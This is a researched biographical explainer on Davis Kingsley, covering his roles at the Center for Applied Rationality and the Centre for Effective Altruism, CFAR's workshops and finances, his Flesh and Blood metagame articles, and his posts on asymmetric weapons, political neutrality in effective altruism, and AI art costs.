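# Davis Kingsley: work at the Center for Applied Rationality and public writing

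## How did Davis Kingsley come to work at the Center for Applied Rationality?

Davis Tower Kingsley is a curriculum developer and instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American nonprofit that teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making at residential workshops. CFAR lists him as current staff and says he has been involved "in one capacity or another" since early 2014. He left the full-time staff before October 2018 and then took a job running events for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

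How Kingsley came to work at CFAR is mostly unknown. He has a bachelor's degree in psychology from Carleton College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, and by early 2014 he was doing some kind of work for CFAR. He does not appear to have published an account of how he got from one to the other, or of how he first met the rationalist community, the people who gathered around the website LessWrong and its project of reasoning better.

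### The organization he joined

CFAR grew out of a worry about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of advanced AI causing a catastrophe. Over the years, he found that people struggled to think clearly about that danger and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way around the problem. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* takes this story from the New York Times. It first lists the organization in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality a year later. Salamon's cofounders were Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch.

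The connection with AI was there from the start, and it funded CFAR for most of the decade. Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. A good part of the workshop fees came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. They were less put off than others by the $3,900 price because they could think of it as spending on the cause.

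The clearest case of recruiting came during Kingsley's first period at CFAR. In July 2015 CFAR ran a three-week summer program for MIRI to find and train mathematicians who might do AI safety research. MIRI paid $85,000 for it and made several hires as a result. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety, and from February 2018 the two organizations ran joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. In February 2020 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, ended its support with an exit grant of $375,000. The workshops also stopped, and in June, during the pandemic, CFAR's staff went on sabbatical.

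None of this shows what Kingsley himself wanted from the job. Working at CFAR in those years is weak evidence of anyone's views about AI, because staff had different reasons for being there. Leah Libresco, who taught and developed classes at CFAR for a year, has written that some people there saw the work as their best contribution against existential risk (dangers that could end humanity), but that this was not her reason. She used to tell people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain".

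### What the workshops taught

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, lasts about four and a half days. Roughly 25 guests live on site with a dozen or so staff and volunteers, take small interactive classes, and spend much of the remaining time applying the techniques to problems in their own lives. By Salamon's count, about 1,900 people have attended a program at least that long.

Five of the techniques come up again and again in CFAR's circles:

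- A trigger-action plan, or TAP, ties a small action to a definite cue, in the form "when X happens, I do Y".
- The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the intuitive part of the mind that predicts what will happen next. Participants learn to consult it, for instance by imagining that a plan has failed and noticing whether they feel surprised.
- Goal factoring means listing the separate aims that an activity serves and looking for a better way to meet each of them.
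- A resolve cycle is a short stretch on a timer, typically five minutes, in which a person tries to solve a problem outright instead of planning to solve it later.
- Double crux is a procedure for two people who disagree. They look together for a question whose answer would change both their minds, and then work on that question.

Suppose someone keeps forgetting to send in receipts after work trips. A TAP might be "when I put my suitcase down inside the front door, I take the receipts out of my wallet and photograph them." The cue will occur anyway and is hard to miss, and the action takes a minute. Resolving to "be better about receipts" wouldn't help, because no particular moment calls it to mind. The person then rehearses the TAP a few times, picturing the suitcase hitting the floor and the wallet coming out, and uses the inner simulator to check whether they will really do it. If they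 picture themselves going straight to bed, the cue is wrong, and the next morning's coffee might be a better one.

In *Why CFAR's Mission?*, Salamon (2016) explained in reply to a reader why CFAR taught this over several days in a rented house, when weekly classes would be cheaper. According to Salamon, CFAR had tried one-hour and three-hour classes, day-long events, and multi-day events where people went home at night. Participants gave much higher scores to "are you glad you came?" after residential events. The staff also thought that people took up the way of thinking more easily when they had put their ordinary commitments aside, and that conversations became more honest as the days went by.

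That is limited evidence, because people can be very glad they came and reason no better afterwards, and the rest is the impression of the people running the course. Another reader objected that spaced practice generally beats cramming. Salamon replied that workshops came with follow-up calls and a continuing alumni community, and granted that the method would be poor for memorizing facts. When a third reader asked for examples of important real-world problems that graduates had solved with these skills, Salamon answered "Not much to point to as yet", adding that some alumni were running start-ups or doing research. Her list of more everyday practice problems gives a fair idea of a class. It included estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting next year, and finding the crux of a disagreement about how many barrels of oil the world bought in 1970, without using the internet.

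### Operations and finance

Kingsley joined CFAR in 2014. CFAR ran nine of its main workshops that year, up from seven the year before, and held its first ones in Europe that November. CFAR says he has since worked in operations, finance, curriculum development and teaching, but doesn't give dates or earlier job titles.

*Davis Kingsley*, an unsourced profile page on me.sh, lists his CFAR jobs from Operations Intern to Finance Manager, with a technician's job at Stanford's medical school somewhere before his management roles. The page correctly lists him as an Events Specialist at the Centre for Effective Altruism, so its other titles may be right. An internship would also be an ordinary way for a psychology graduate to join a small nonprofit. But no CFAR document found so far confirms either CFAR title, so it seems best to treat both as only plausible.

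His full-time status is more certain. In October 2015 he was one of six full-time staff, along with Salamon, Galef, Smith, the researcher Dan Keys, and Kenzi Amodei, who ran operations. Two more people joined that autumn: Pete Michaud, to manage the organization, and Duncan Sabien, an educator who later directed the curriculum.

CFAR had six or eight people and no separate operations or finance departments. Everyone split their time among logistics, class design, teaching and data analysis, in proportions that kept changing. Between workshops, the staff spent much of their working day on bookkeeping, venue searches and keeping up with alumni. One of CFAR's main efforts in 2015 was to turn those chores into routines so that people could specialize.

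CFAR's budget was small enough that someone had to watch it closely. It spent about $40,000 a month in 2015, and by the last quarter about $30,000 of that was payroll. A bit over half of its money came from donations. The four main workshops brought in around $123,000 after their direct costs, or about $31,000 each, so one successful workshop covered a little over three weeks of expenses. In December CFAR was about $14,000 ahead for the year, but rent and salaries were due at the end of the month, and it expected to finish the year $30,000 behind unless more money came in.

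A grant proposal, CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*, gives the best picture of the work itself. It is undated but probably belongs to the application for a large Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and it lists what CFAR promised to be able to do if it got the money. Within six months, CFAR would be able to state quickly how much it had raised and spent over a given period, using figures no more than a month old. It would send donation receipts automatically and clean up its donor database. Within a year, every employee would know what they were and were not responsible for. The proposal also covers the work of handling workshop guests. Staff had to sell each person a place, assess requests for financial aid, chase the deposit and then the balance, ask about food allergies, and produce name badges and workbooks. CFAR wanted software to do much of this.

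These targets probably covered things CFAR wasn't already doing well. CFAR expected to hit about 80 percent of them with the grant and about 15 percent without it, because without the money its managers would be busy selling workshop seats. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. In a passage that Rice and Naik reproduce, it also wrote that it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and had seen only limited improvement in the previous two years, with the possible exception of the summer program for MIRI.

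Kingsley worked on operations and finance during those two years, but Amodei headed operations, the executives set priorities, and nothing public connects Kingsley with any particular system, good or bad. The criticism therefore can't be taken as a judgment of him, though the proposal does show what kind of job it was. Salamon also recalls that many of the staff worked sixty hours a week or more in the years to 2020.

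The date of his departure is uncertain. A colleague who joined in October 2015 and left three years later recalled that four of the original six left during that time, in the order Amodei, Galef, Kingsley, Smith. Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016 to lead a spin-off project, which stayed within CFAR for a while. If the order is right, Kingsley probably left the full-time staff between the end of 2016 and the autumn of 2018. He seems to have given no public reason.

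### The Centre for Effective Altruism

His next known job was at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism movement, partly by running its main conferences, EA Global. On 1 November 2018, CEA (2018) announced Kingsley as one of six new staff members, all on three-month trials. He was an Events Specialist who would take over managing its "individual outreach retreats". In September, CEA was still holding in-person trials and making offers for some vacancies, including events work, so he most likely started in the weeks before the announcement.

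CEA held the first of these retreats that February, for about twenty people who were doing, or considering, outreach and training for effective altruists working on what they considered the world's most pressing problems (CEA, 2018). The program included training in rationality and productivity, and CFAR helped with the content. At the time, CEA planned to hold about one event a month on varying themes, with guests such as operations managers or the movement's leaders. Later that year, CEA described its retreats as support for promising people who wanted to make "high-impact plan changes", which generally means changing careers.

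This was familiar to someone with Kingsley's background. It involved a small group, a few days away, some of the same classes, and a lot of logistics. CEA plausibly hired him for that reason, but this is a guess.

Kingsley briefly mentioned the job in an online discussion about who gets to speak at EA Global. He said that he had worked in events for CEA some years earlier but had not managed admissions to the conference or selected its keynote speakers. That fits the announcement that he would work on retreats, not conferences.

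It is not clear how long Kingsley stayed at CEA. A three-month trial that began in autumn 2018 would have ended around the new year or soon after, and CEA does not seem to have published its outcome. By late March 2019 the organization was between chief executives, and CEA (2019) reported that its events team was concentrating on EA Global. The update did not mention the individual outreach retreats or Kingsley. He may have moved to other events work or already left.

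## What does he do at the center now?

CFAR lists Kingsley as one of six curriculum developers and instructors under its president, Salamon. The other five are Jack Carroll, Preston Greene, Stephanie Payor, Divia Eden and John Salvatier. He works part-time, developing and teaching classes, coaching individuals, and writing and editing for the organization. His teaching is harder to trace than his writing because CFAR rarely names the instructors at a particular workshop.

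### His return

Nobody seems to have published the date of Kingsley's return to CFAR. His last dated job before returning was at CEA in autumn 2018, and by June 2025 he was on a CFAR team developing new workshops. He may have kept some ties to CFAR throughout. Arbor Summer Camp's *CFAR mini-workshop*, the sign-up page for a course he taught that month with Carroll, describes them as experienced instructors who had taught at "many, many workshops and events". CFAR ran few workshops after early 2020, so most of that teaching probably dates from before then. He could have done it as a full-time staff member or part-time afterwards.

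The main exception in the quiet years was a series of four free workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022. John Steidley and Irena Kotíková organized them to overlap with the Prague Fall Season, a program of the organization Epistea. Kingsley (2025) calls the workshops successful in *2022 Czech Workshops*, which he wrote to fill a gap in the history on CFAR's website. It is unknown whether he taught at them, because he names the two organizers but no instructors, and the "we" he uses throughout means CFAR as an organization.

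His first teaching with a definite date was on June 1, 2024, when LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers and their readers, scheduled three sessions with him. One was on the lessons of general semantics, Alfred Korzybski's 1930s program for keeping descriptions distinct from the things they describe. Another taught negative visualization, a Stoic exercise in which people imagine losing something they value. The third was on resolve cycles, a standard CFAR technique. Kingsley later wrote that he attended for one day and spent a good part of it giving sessions and talking to people afterwards. The schedule lists the last two sessions as "applied rationality" classes without mentioning CFAR, so it doesn't show that he was working for CFAR at the time.

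### The Arbor mini-workshop

A year later, Kingsley noticed that Arbor Summer Camp, a gathering of about 300 people in Berkeley, was looking for sessions. Kingsley (2025) recalled in *Experimental Mini-Workshop (June 2025)* that he first meant to teach a few rationality classes by himself. Several other instructors then joined, and the plan grew into a short workshop, although the camp's page names only him and Carroll as teachers.

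The workshop ran from Monday afternoon, June 2, to midday on Thursday. About half the material was classic CFAR and half was experimental. In the experimental half, CFAR aimed to treat participants as "fellow investigators" and to keep the techniques from overriding the rest of a person's mind. CFAR advertised the workshop at $750 plus $450 for the camp, well under its old price for a full workshop, and warned people not to expect much polish. Participants spent meals and evenings with everyone else at the camp, so it was less of a retreat than usual.

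A series of test sessions followed, in which volunteers spent about an hour trying unfinished classes, and by September 2025 CFAR had announced a return to full workshops. Kingsley writes that the course at Arbor got the staff "hyped up to do more". The course was probably more the occasion for the relaunch than its cause, since Salamon has said that restarting CFAR took her five years and that she first tried her ideas in a couple of smaller settings, perhaps including the Arbor course.

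### The relaunched workshops

CFAR announced two pilot workshops, one in California from November 5 to 9, 2025, and one near Austin, Texas, from January 21 to 25, 2026. Each was to have five instructors and the usual number of participants. The fee was $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and participants could ask for a refund if they decided two weeks after getting home that the workshop hadn't been worth it. The November workshop was the first mainline one since the Czech series, and CFAR reported that it "went quite well".

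About two-thirds of the curriculum is classic material, most of which someone who attended in 2016 would recognize. The new third is called "honoring who-ness". Salamon has no precise definition of who-ness, but she uses it for something like the part of a person that takes pride in work and has energy for it. The worry behind the new material is that people can run their own minds the way a heavy-handed government runs a country, imposing tidy plans on things they don't understand. The announced topics included pride in craftsmanship and, as a metaphor for the mind, the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how an economy pools knowledge that no single person has. Participants might also keep a "surprise log" of times when their own reactions surprised them.

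The most popular activity in November was Questing. For three and a half hours on the fourth day, participants took turns as "hero" and "sidekick" in blocks of about ten minutes. The hero worked on anything they liked, and the sidekick helped however the hero asked. According to Salamon, similar exercises at the old workshops left many people feeling hurried or attacked, while this one felt friendly and scored highest in the exit survey. That is encouraging, though the evidence comes from one workshop and from people who had just enjoyed themselves.

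*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, which describes the Austin workshop despite its title, is a more detailed and more mixed account by a participant. Classes had six to ten students and one instructor. The best ones began with about twenty minutes of practical examples, followed by forty minutes of practice in pairs with a worksheet. In a class on noticing when the mind has swapped a hard question for an easier one, the participant realized they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining their own. Talking to instructors during Questing saved them at least 20 hours on a research problem. But they could not follow some of the more theoretical or ideological classes, and they thought the trip from Australia might still not have been worth the time.

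The participant had gone partly because of a 2015 survey that compared 135 people's answers before and after a CFAR workshop. Satisfaction with work or school had risen, with an effect size of 0.36, which the participant compared favorably with that of antidepressants. A reader pointed out that antidepressant trials have a control group and the survey had none. People who sign up for such a workshop are often trying to improve their lives anyway. The participant agreed and suggested comparing CFAR's guests with people who go to other rationalist gatherings.

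On June 16, 2026, Kingsley and Preston Greene announced the third workshop in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, inviting applications for September 30 to October 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Greene is a philosopher who previously taught rationality classes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The two wanted the workshop to feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists", with ideas from other philosophical traditions alongside the standard material. The first half would be mostly classes, and the second would help people integrate the new skills with the ones they already had.

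In December 2025, CFAR expected to hold about four mainline workshops in 2026. By mid-June it had held one and was announcing the second, so it was probably behind schedule. No public source has turned up that describes how the autumn workshop went or confirms that it took place.

Given his job, Kingsley probably taught at some of these three workshops, but nothing confirms it for any of them. Salamon mentions Carroll and Greene as instructors in November, and the participant's account of Austin doesn't name its instructors. Each pilot had places for five instructors, and CFAR now lists seven people who could fill them, counting Salamon, so some of them may well not have taught.

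### Hours and money

Between 2012 and 2020, full-time staff did most of CFAR's teaching and curriculum development. Now all the instructors are very part-time, and CFAR pays them by the hour. In *What’s going on at CFAR?*, the fundraising post from the end of 2025, Salamon gives two main reasons. First, she thinks this arrangement is healthier. Many of the old instructors had a very hard time, and she compares them to traveling bands because they were often exhausted, did emotionally intense work away from home, and had to keep going regardless. Second, she wants the staff to be able to ask whether CFAR should change completely or shut down, which is much easier for people who don't depend on it for their whole income and sense of purpose.

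The arrangement also saves donors money. Salamon finds that trying out classes on volunteers and colleagues for a few hours a week is enough to keep her thinking about them the rest of the time. CFAR's 2026 budget suggests that these jobs are small. It includes about $25,000 for all curriculum development outside the workshops, which would be less than $3,600 each if shared equally among the seven people on the staff page. They would also earn something for teaching, and some may do administrative work. CFAR hasn't published Kingsley's hours or pay, but it would be surprising if CFAR were his only source of income.

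The workshops themselves lose money. The one in November lost about $28,400, whereas a typical mainline workshop in 2015 brought in about $31,000 more than its direct costs. The figures aren't quite comparable, because in 2015 the instructors were on salary and their pay probably didn't count as a workshop cost. CFAR said a workshop with 25 people paying full price would make a profit, so the loss came from some mix of empty places and financial aid. It expected to lose about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026.

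At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000 available, enough for four months, and thought it needed another $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through the next year. It could also sell its venue in Bodega Bay, California, which would pay for a few more years. Salamon wrote that if CFAR couldn't support itself in its new form, she would close it rather than return to the old one.

### The fundraising post

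The old form had depended heavily on AI. CFAR (2025) published the post in late December as part of a series on what it had changed its mind about. In it, Salamon wrote that CFAR's work is not "backchained" from AI safety, meaning that CFAR doesn't decide what to teach by working backward from an outcome it wants for AI. It also isn't trying to recruit people into AI safety work or persuade them to support better AI policies. This reverses the policy she had announced in December 2016. She regrets having paid most attention to workshop guests who might do good AI safety research or give money. She called her own reasons for working at CFAR complicated, writing that they "do and don't relate to AI safety".

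Kingsley had a large part in the writing. In a footnote, Salamon thanks four people and singles him out for discussing "practically every sentence", rewriting many of them and making the post much easier to read. The post is very long and covers CFAR's budget, principles and past mistakes, so this must have taken a lot of work. His editing doesn't mean he agrees with the position on AI, and in the same footnote Salamon claims any remaining "wrong opinions" as her own.

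The post also acknowledges that some people think CFAR shouldn't have restarted. The strongest public objection came from Duncan Sabien, its former curriculum director, who wrote under the relaunch announcement that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending its workshops. He thought the old workshops hadn't reliably put participants' interests first, because of agendas that participants weren't always told about, and he saw no reason to expect better now. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95 percent of participants, and said he wasn't free to be more specific.

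Salamon replied that she had always felt a duty of care, and had generally told participants when she was interested in them for AI safety work. She accepted a different criticism, that CFAR had distorted how people think in groups, and suspected that some participants had come away with damage too subtle for anyone to notice easily. An outsider can't really settle the dispute without particular cases.

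### Coaching

Kingsley also offers individual coaching through CFAR. His coaching profile, *Davis Tower Kingsley*, lists help with making decisions, handling uncertainty and applying Stoic philosophy in daily life. He doesn't give prices or say how many people he has coached. He also taught a class at LessOnline on negative visualization, a Stoic practice.

He also offers strategy coaching, including for competitive card and miniatures games, in which he has won major tournaments. This coaching has something in common with CFAR's approach. In the fundraising post, Salamon uses chess to explain why she wants people to act on their own judgment. If you play the moves that look good to you, she argues, your opponent will often show you exactly where you went wrong, and you learn less by playing a friend's recommended moves.

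## What has he written and argued in public?

Kingsley has written regularly about a card game and occasionally about how people argue, the politics of effective altruism, and AI.

### Card games

In Flesh and Blood, each player fights as a hero, with a deck suited to that hero's abilities. Its publisher, Legend Story Studios, introduced Kingsley as a guest analyst on February 17, 2022, before a season of ProQuest tournaments that led up to the game's first Pro Tour. In *Introducing Davis Kingsley* (2022), he wrote that he had played various tabletop games, some fairly competitively, before switching mainly to Flesh and Blood. He had been covering the game on his blog, in The Rathe Times and in videos.

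His subject was the metagame, the mix of heroes and decks that players bring to tournaments. A deck that beats the most popular hero can be a good choice even if it does badly against some others, so competitive players want to know what everyone else is playing. Kingsley had kept a spreadsheet of tournament results that other players helped fill in. For ProQuest, the publisher gave him its own data, and he wrote weekly articles about it.

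Each week he counted how many people played each hero, how many of them reached the top eight, and how many won. He divided wins by players to get what he calls a conversion rate, so that a hero wouldn't look strong merely because many people chose it. *Metagame Breakdown ProQuest Week One* covers the first weekend, for which he had data on 53 events and 2,035 players. He could use only 1,628 of those players because some stores hadn't recorded everyone's hero, and he warned readers that the figures were approximate.

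His last article, *ProQuest Metagame Recap*, gave these totals for the season:

| Hero | Players | Event wins | Share of players | Share of wins | Wins per 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, Star of the Show | 1,500 | 108 | 22.2% | 42.0% | 7.2 |
| Prism | 1,085 | 58 | 16.1% | 22.6% | 5.3 |
| Viserai | 985 | 36 | 14.6% | 14.0% | 3.7 |
| Chane | 463 | 19 | 6.9% | 7.4% | 4.1 |
| The other twelve heroes | 2,719 | 36 | 40.3% | 14.0% | 1.3 |

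Bravo, Star of the Show was a new hero who could combine cards of three elements into one very strong attack and often attack again in the same turn. Kingsley wrote that decks early in the season contained almost nothing but elemental cards, so that the ability would work reliably, while later ones gave up some reliability for more powerful cards.

Despite Bravo's results, Kingsley concluded that there was no single "must play" build. Bravo's share of wins had slipped from 47 percent in the first week to 39 percent in the fourth, and he thought players were finding answers. He also had a precedent in Briar, a hero that had won more than half of the previous national championships. Briar did not prevail in Australia and New Zealand, where the pandemic had delayed the events by a few months, giving players time to prepare.

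The decline in Bravo's results is weak evidence for this. Most of it came after the first weekend, and a change of that size could easily be luck with only 50 to 80 events a week. Kingsley also named Chane the "most underrated" hero, because Chane's players won slightly more often than players of Viserai, who was far more popular. But Chane won 19 events and would have won 17 at Viserai's rate. The evidence for Bravo's lead is much stronger, since his players won at nearly twice the average rate, although stronger players may have chosen the strongest hero.

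The regional figures varied widely. Bravo won 66 percent of events in New Zealand and 24 percent in Australia. Kingsley had already cautioned in *ProQuest Week Three Metagame* that some regions had too few events to be sure of anything.

He began the last article by correcting the one before it, *ProQuest Week Four Metagame*, which had credited Bravo with 54 percent of the season's wins. The count of 108 wins was right, but he had divided it by the 200 wins recorded up to the week before instead of the 257 recorded by then.

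Kingsley says on his coaching profile that he has been "world #1 by Elo", a rating system from chess that moves players up or down after each game, depending on the strength of the opponent. He doesn't say which game this was or when, and no other source found so far names the game. His 2022 introduction doesn't mention a ranking or title in Flesh and Blood, so he probably reached first place in another game, or after he wrote it. The ProQuest articles cited here report only one of his own matches, which he lost.

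### Asymmetric weapons

In June 2019 Kingsley published a short post on LessWrong about the term "asymmetric weapon", coined by Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists read. Alexander had applied it to logical debate, which he said was stronger in the hands of "the good guys". He thought violence and rhetoric worked equally well for both sides, since anyone can throw a punch or make a stirring speech, but that logic, used properly, could only prove things that are true. He admitted that the ideal conditions for this, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, might never occur.

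Kingsley supported methods that favor the truth, but he objected that a method can be asymmetric in any direction. Physical violence favors the strong, shouting people down favors the loud, and television advertising favors people with more money.

Kingsley argued on LessWrong that people in a dispute tend to push for methods that suit them, since a basic principle of strategy is to move a conflict to where you are strong and your opponent is weak. Someone who is popular locally gains if the dispute becomes a popularity contest, and someone who stays calm easily gains from a rule against displays of emotion. He thought that methods favoring error or fashion were at least as likely to find promoters as methods favoring truth. The promoters needn't be cynical, because people respond to incentives and may not notice they are doing so.

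He also mentioned that people with a lot of free time benefit from slow procedures. Suppose a club of 40 is deciding whether to move its weekly meeting. Thirty members want to move it, but they have small children or work long hours, and only six of them can come to the evening discussions. Ten want no change, and eight of those are retired and come to everything. The vote at the last discussion is eight to six against moving, though nobody has lied or argued badly. The eight may sincerely believe that long discussions lead to better decisions, partly because long discussions have always gone well for them, and they will suggest one again next time. They may even be right that a longer discussion turns up more considerations, which makes the bias harder to see.

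Some readers thought Kingsley had stretched the term. One wrote that Alexander meant only weapons that favor what is good and true, and wanted to distinguish that advantage from all others. This seems correct about Alexander, but *Asymmetric Weapons* by Yoav Ravid (2021), LessWrong's reference entry on the term, says that Alexander mainly distinguishes strategies that favor the good side from strategies that favor neither. That leaves out strategies that favor the bad side, which the entry credits Kingsley with pointing out.

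Kingsley also wrote that violence is "asymmetric in a bad direction", arguing that fascists are better at it than his readers. A commenter objected that the fascists had lost the most violent conflict in history. The reply, which quoted an essay linked in the post, was that it took a war of unprecedented scale to unite people against the fascists, who had gained a lot of ground first. On this view, they "punched well above their weight" and lost only because of American industry and Soviet manpower.

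The next person to reply said that industry and manpower are not accidental, because a country needs productive cooperation to make weapons and enough popular support that its people will fight for it instead of overthrowing it. Another reader added that people have conquered most places on earth many times over, so if violence favored the bad, there ought to be no goodness left. On the other side, someone pointed out that the United States got much of the land and resources behind its industry by invading Native American territory, which also took a lot of cooperation. A narrower point was that the German army may well have fought better man for man, but it isn't clear that fascism was the reason, and the army lost, so it wasn't good enough at violence if that means winning.

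The critics make the stronger case in this exchange. Fascists might win most street fights and still lose wars, because large coalitions have an advantage in wars. But Kingsley's argument doesn't depend on this example. It only requires that violence sometimes favors people for reasons other than being right, and one of the critics granted that military power and goodness are not identical.

Kingsley has made related points in LessWrong comments. In one discussion he wanted to set aside particular controversies and ask what general rules would help a community avoid falling for things. In another he criticized "fake frameworks", models that people use because they seem helpful, not because they believe them to be literally true. An essay by "Val" had praised the practice in 2017. Kingsley thought it had proved "quite misguided" in practice, and that its appeal in principle made it more dangerous.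 He wrote that the people most interested in such frameworks are often not the ones who judge them most soberly. His worry about weapons is similar, since in both cases a method can attract people for reasons that have little to do with whether it leads them to the truth.

### Political neutrality in effective altruism

Kingsley thinks effective altruism should be "a big tent that is mostly politically neutral". He made part of the case on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, probably in June 2024. Someone had complained in a post about "race science", meaning claims of inborn differences between races, at Manifest, a conference Kingsley had not attended. The writer ended by wondering whether half the people there next time would be Republicans and "the Thielosphere", the circle around the investor Peter Thiel.

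Kingsley found the report concerning and hoped the organizers would act, but he thought it "really bizarre and extreme" to lump Republicans together with scientific racists. He wrote that he would probably consider it a major success if half the people at the next EA Global were Republicans or leaned conservative, though he said he wasn't a Republican himself. He feared that EA would become "just another political thing" and so achieve much less.

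As evidence, he cited a survey in which more than 75 percent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left or center-left and less than 3 percent on the right or center-right. These figures match *EA Survey 2022*, in which 76.6 percent of the 3,567 respondents leaned left and 2.9 percent leaned right. By 2024 the shares were 70 percent and 4.5 percent, with about 12 percent in the center and 7 percent libertarian. People on the left still outnumbered people on the right by more than 15 to one, down from about 26 to one. The change may not mean much, because far fewer people seem to have answered in 2024 and the 2022 result may have been unusually high.

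In another, apparently later comment, Kingsley wrote that one of his "biggest regrets in EA" was not speaking out more boldly about this. He thought major figures and organizations had made a serious error by openly supporting Democratic politics as one of EA's ways of doing good. His concern went back to talk of phone banking for Hillary Clinton, which struck him at the time as "surprising misconduct". He had objected in private and in minor ways, and he wasn't sure that saying more would have solved the problem.

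The survey shows that EA's membership is politically lopsided, as this argument claims, but not that political endorsements made it so. In a separate discussion, a forum user called the skew an "artifact" of EA's appeal to educated urban professionals, who call themselves left-wing to signal that they belong. The user thought most of them are really technocratic liberals whose views would fit in the moderate wing of either American party. Even if that is true, it might not reassure a conservative who is deciding whether to attend a conference.

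Others on the forum think the movement has paid too little attention to politics. In the comments on *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an August 2025 post, one person called the cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, probably the biggest event in global health this decade and said they had surprised most people. Another replied that failing to foresee the cuts was a clear mistake, and that the death toll would have justified at least a moderate, bipartisan effort. Kingsley could accept such an effort, because working with both parties is compatible with being mostly neutral.

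He would find it harder to agree with another forum writer, who recommended "fierce partisanship" in the short term. That writer wasn't afraid this would tear the movement apart, because hardly anyone in it seemed to support Trump. Kingsley considers that political imbalance a serious weakness.

Kingsley ends his comment about regret by saying the error now seems "very relevant to the current AI safety debates", but he doesn't explain how. He may have meant that AI safety laws would need votes from both parties, and that Republicans are likely to distrust proposals from a movement they associate with Democrats.

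### AI

Kingsley has said little in public about AI for someone who has spent so long at CFAR. Nothing has turned up under his name that forecasts when very advanced AI will arrive, estimates how dangerous it will be, or takes a position on how to make it safe. He may have said more on his X account, @DavisKingsley.

His one substantial piece on the subject is about illustrations for card games. In *AI art isn't "about to shake things up". It's already here*, published on August 22, 2022, Kingsley argued that AI had already begun to disrupt commercial art, which some people still expected to happen soon. He had helped test and develop card games, though not as a professional designer. As he understood it, a good card illustration cost $200 to $1,000, and a set might need a hundred or more, so the art cost at least $20,000. With the image generator Midjourney, he could get it for a $50 monthly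 subscription, 400 times less. The images couldn't yet include text reliably, but at that price he was happy to plan around that.

One reader thought the disagreement was mostly about words, since Kingsley said the disruption had arrived because the technology was good enough, while other people were waiting for artists to lose jobs or for prices to move. Another doubted that AI could replace the illustrators of Magic: The Gathering, whose cards have to fit together in precise ways. If the instructions for a picture named a character's guild, for instance, the artist would be expected to know the guild's colors and perhaps include its logo. This reader thought AI art would suit a new game better.

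The most useful objection came from a user named Raemon, who had worked on LessWrong's artwork and thought Kingsley had left out the cost of people's time. Raemon guessed that a usable image took about half an hour, including failed attempts, and that AI made art 10 to 20 times cheaper. Kingsley replied that hiring an artist also takes time, since someone has to look at sketches and ask for changes, often after a long wait, whereas a bad AI image appears almost at once and can be replaced just as quickly. Raemon found that reasonable, but thought much of the work with an image generator was closer to making art than to directing it.

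Kingsley's reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the factor of 400. A hundred images at half an hour each would take 50 hours, or $2,000 of work at $40 an hour. Even if directing human artists took just as long, the human art would cost about $22,000 in total and the AI art about $2,050, which makes AI about 11 times cheaper. That was still enough to change the industry, as Raemon agreed.

Kingsley has written less about AI companies. On the EA Forum, probably in 2023, he replied to an anonymous post that people at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were probably already thinking about "considerations like this", and that he wasn't sure the post was needed. His reply doesn't show whether he approves of the company. He also posted on LessWrong about Amazon's plan to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

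Around the same time, he complained in a LessWrong comment that he was "rather annoyed by all the AI discussion" on the site and had become much less engaged. He wanted more about rationality. Posts about AI had multiplied there since April 2022 and often took up almost the whole front page.
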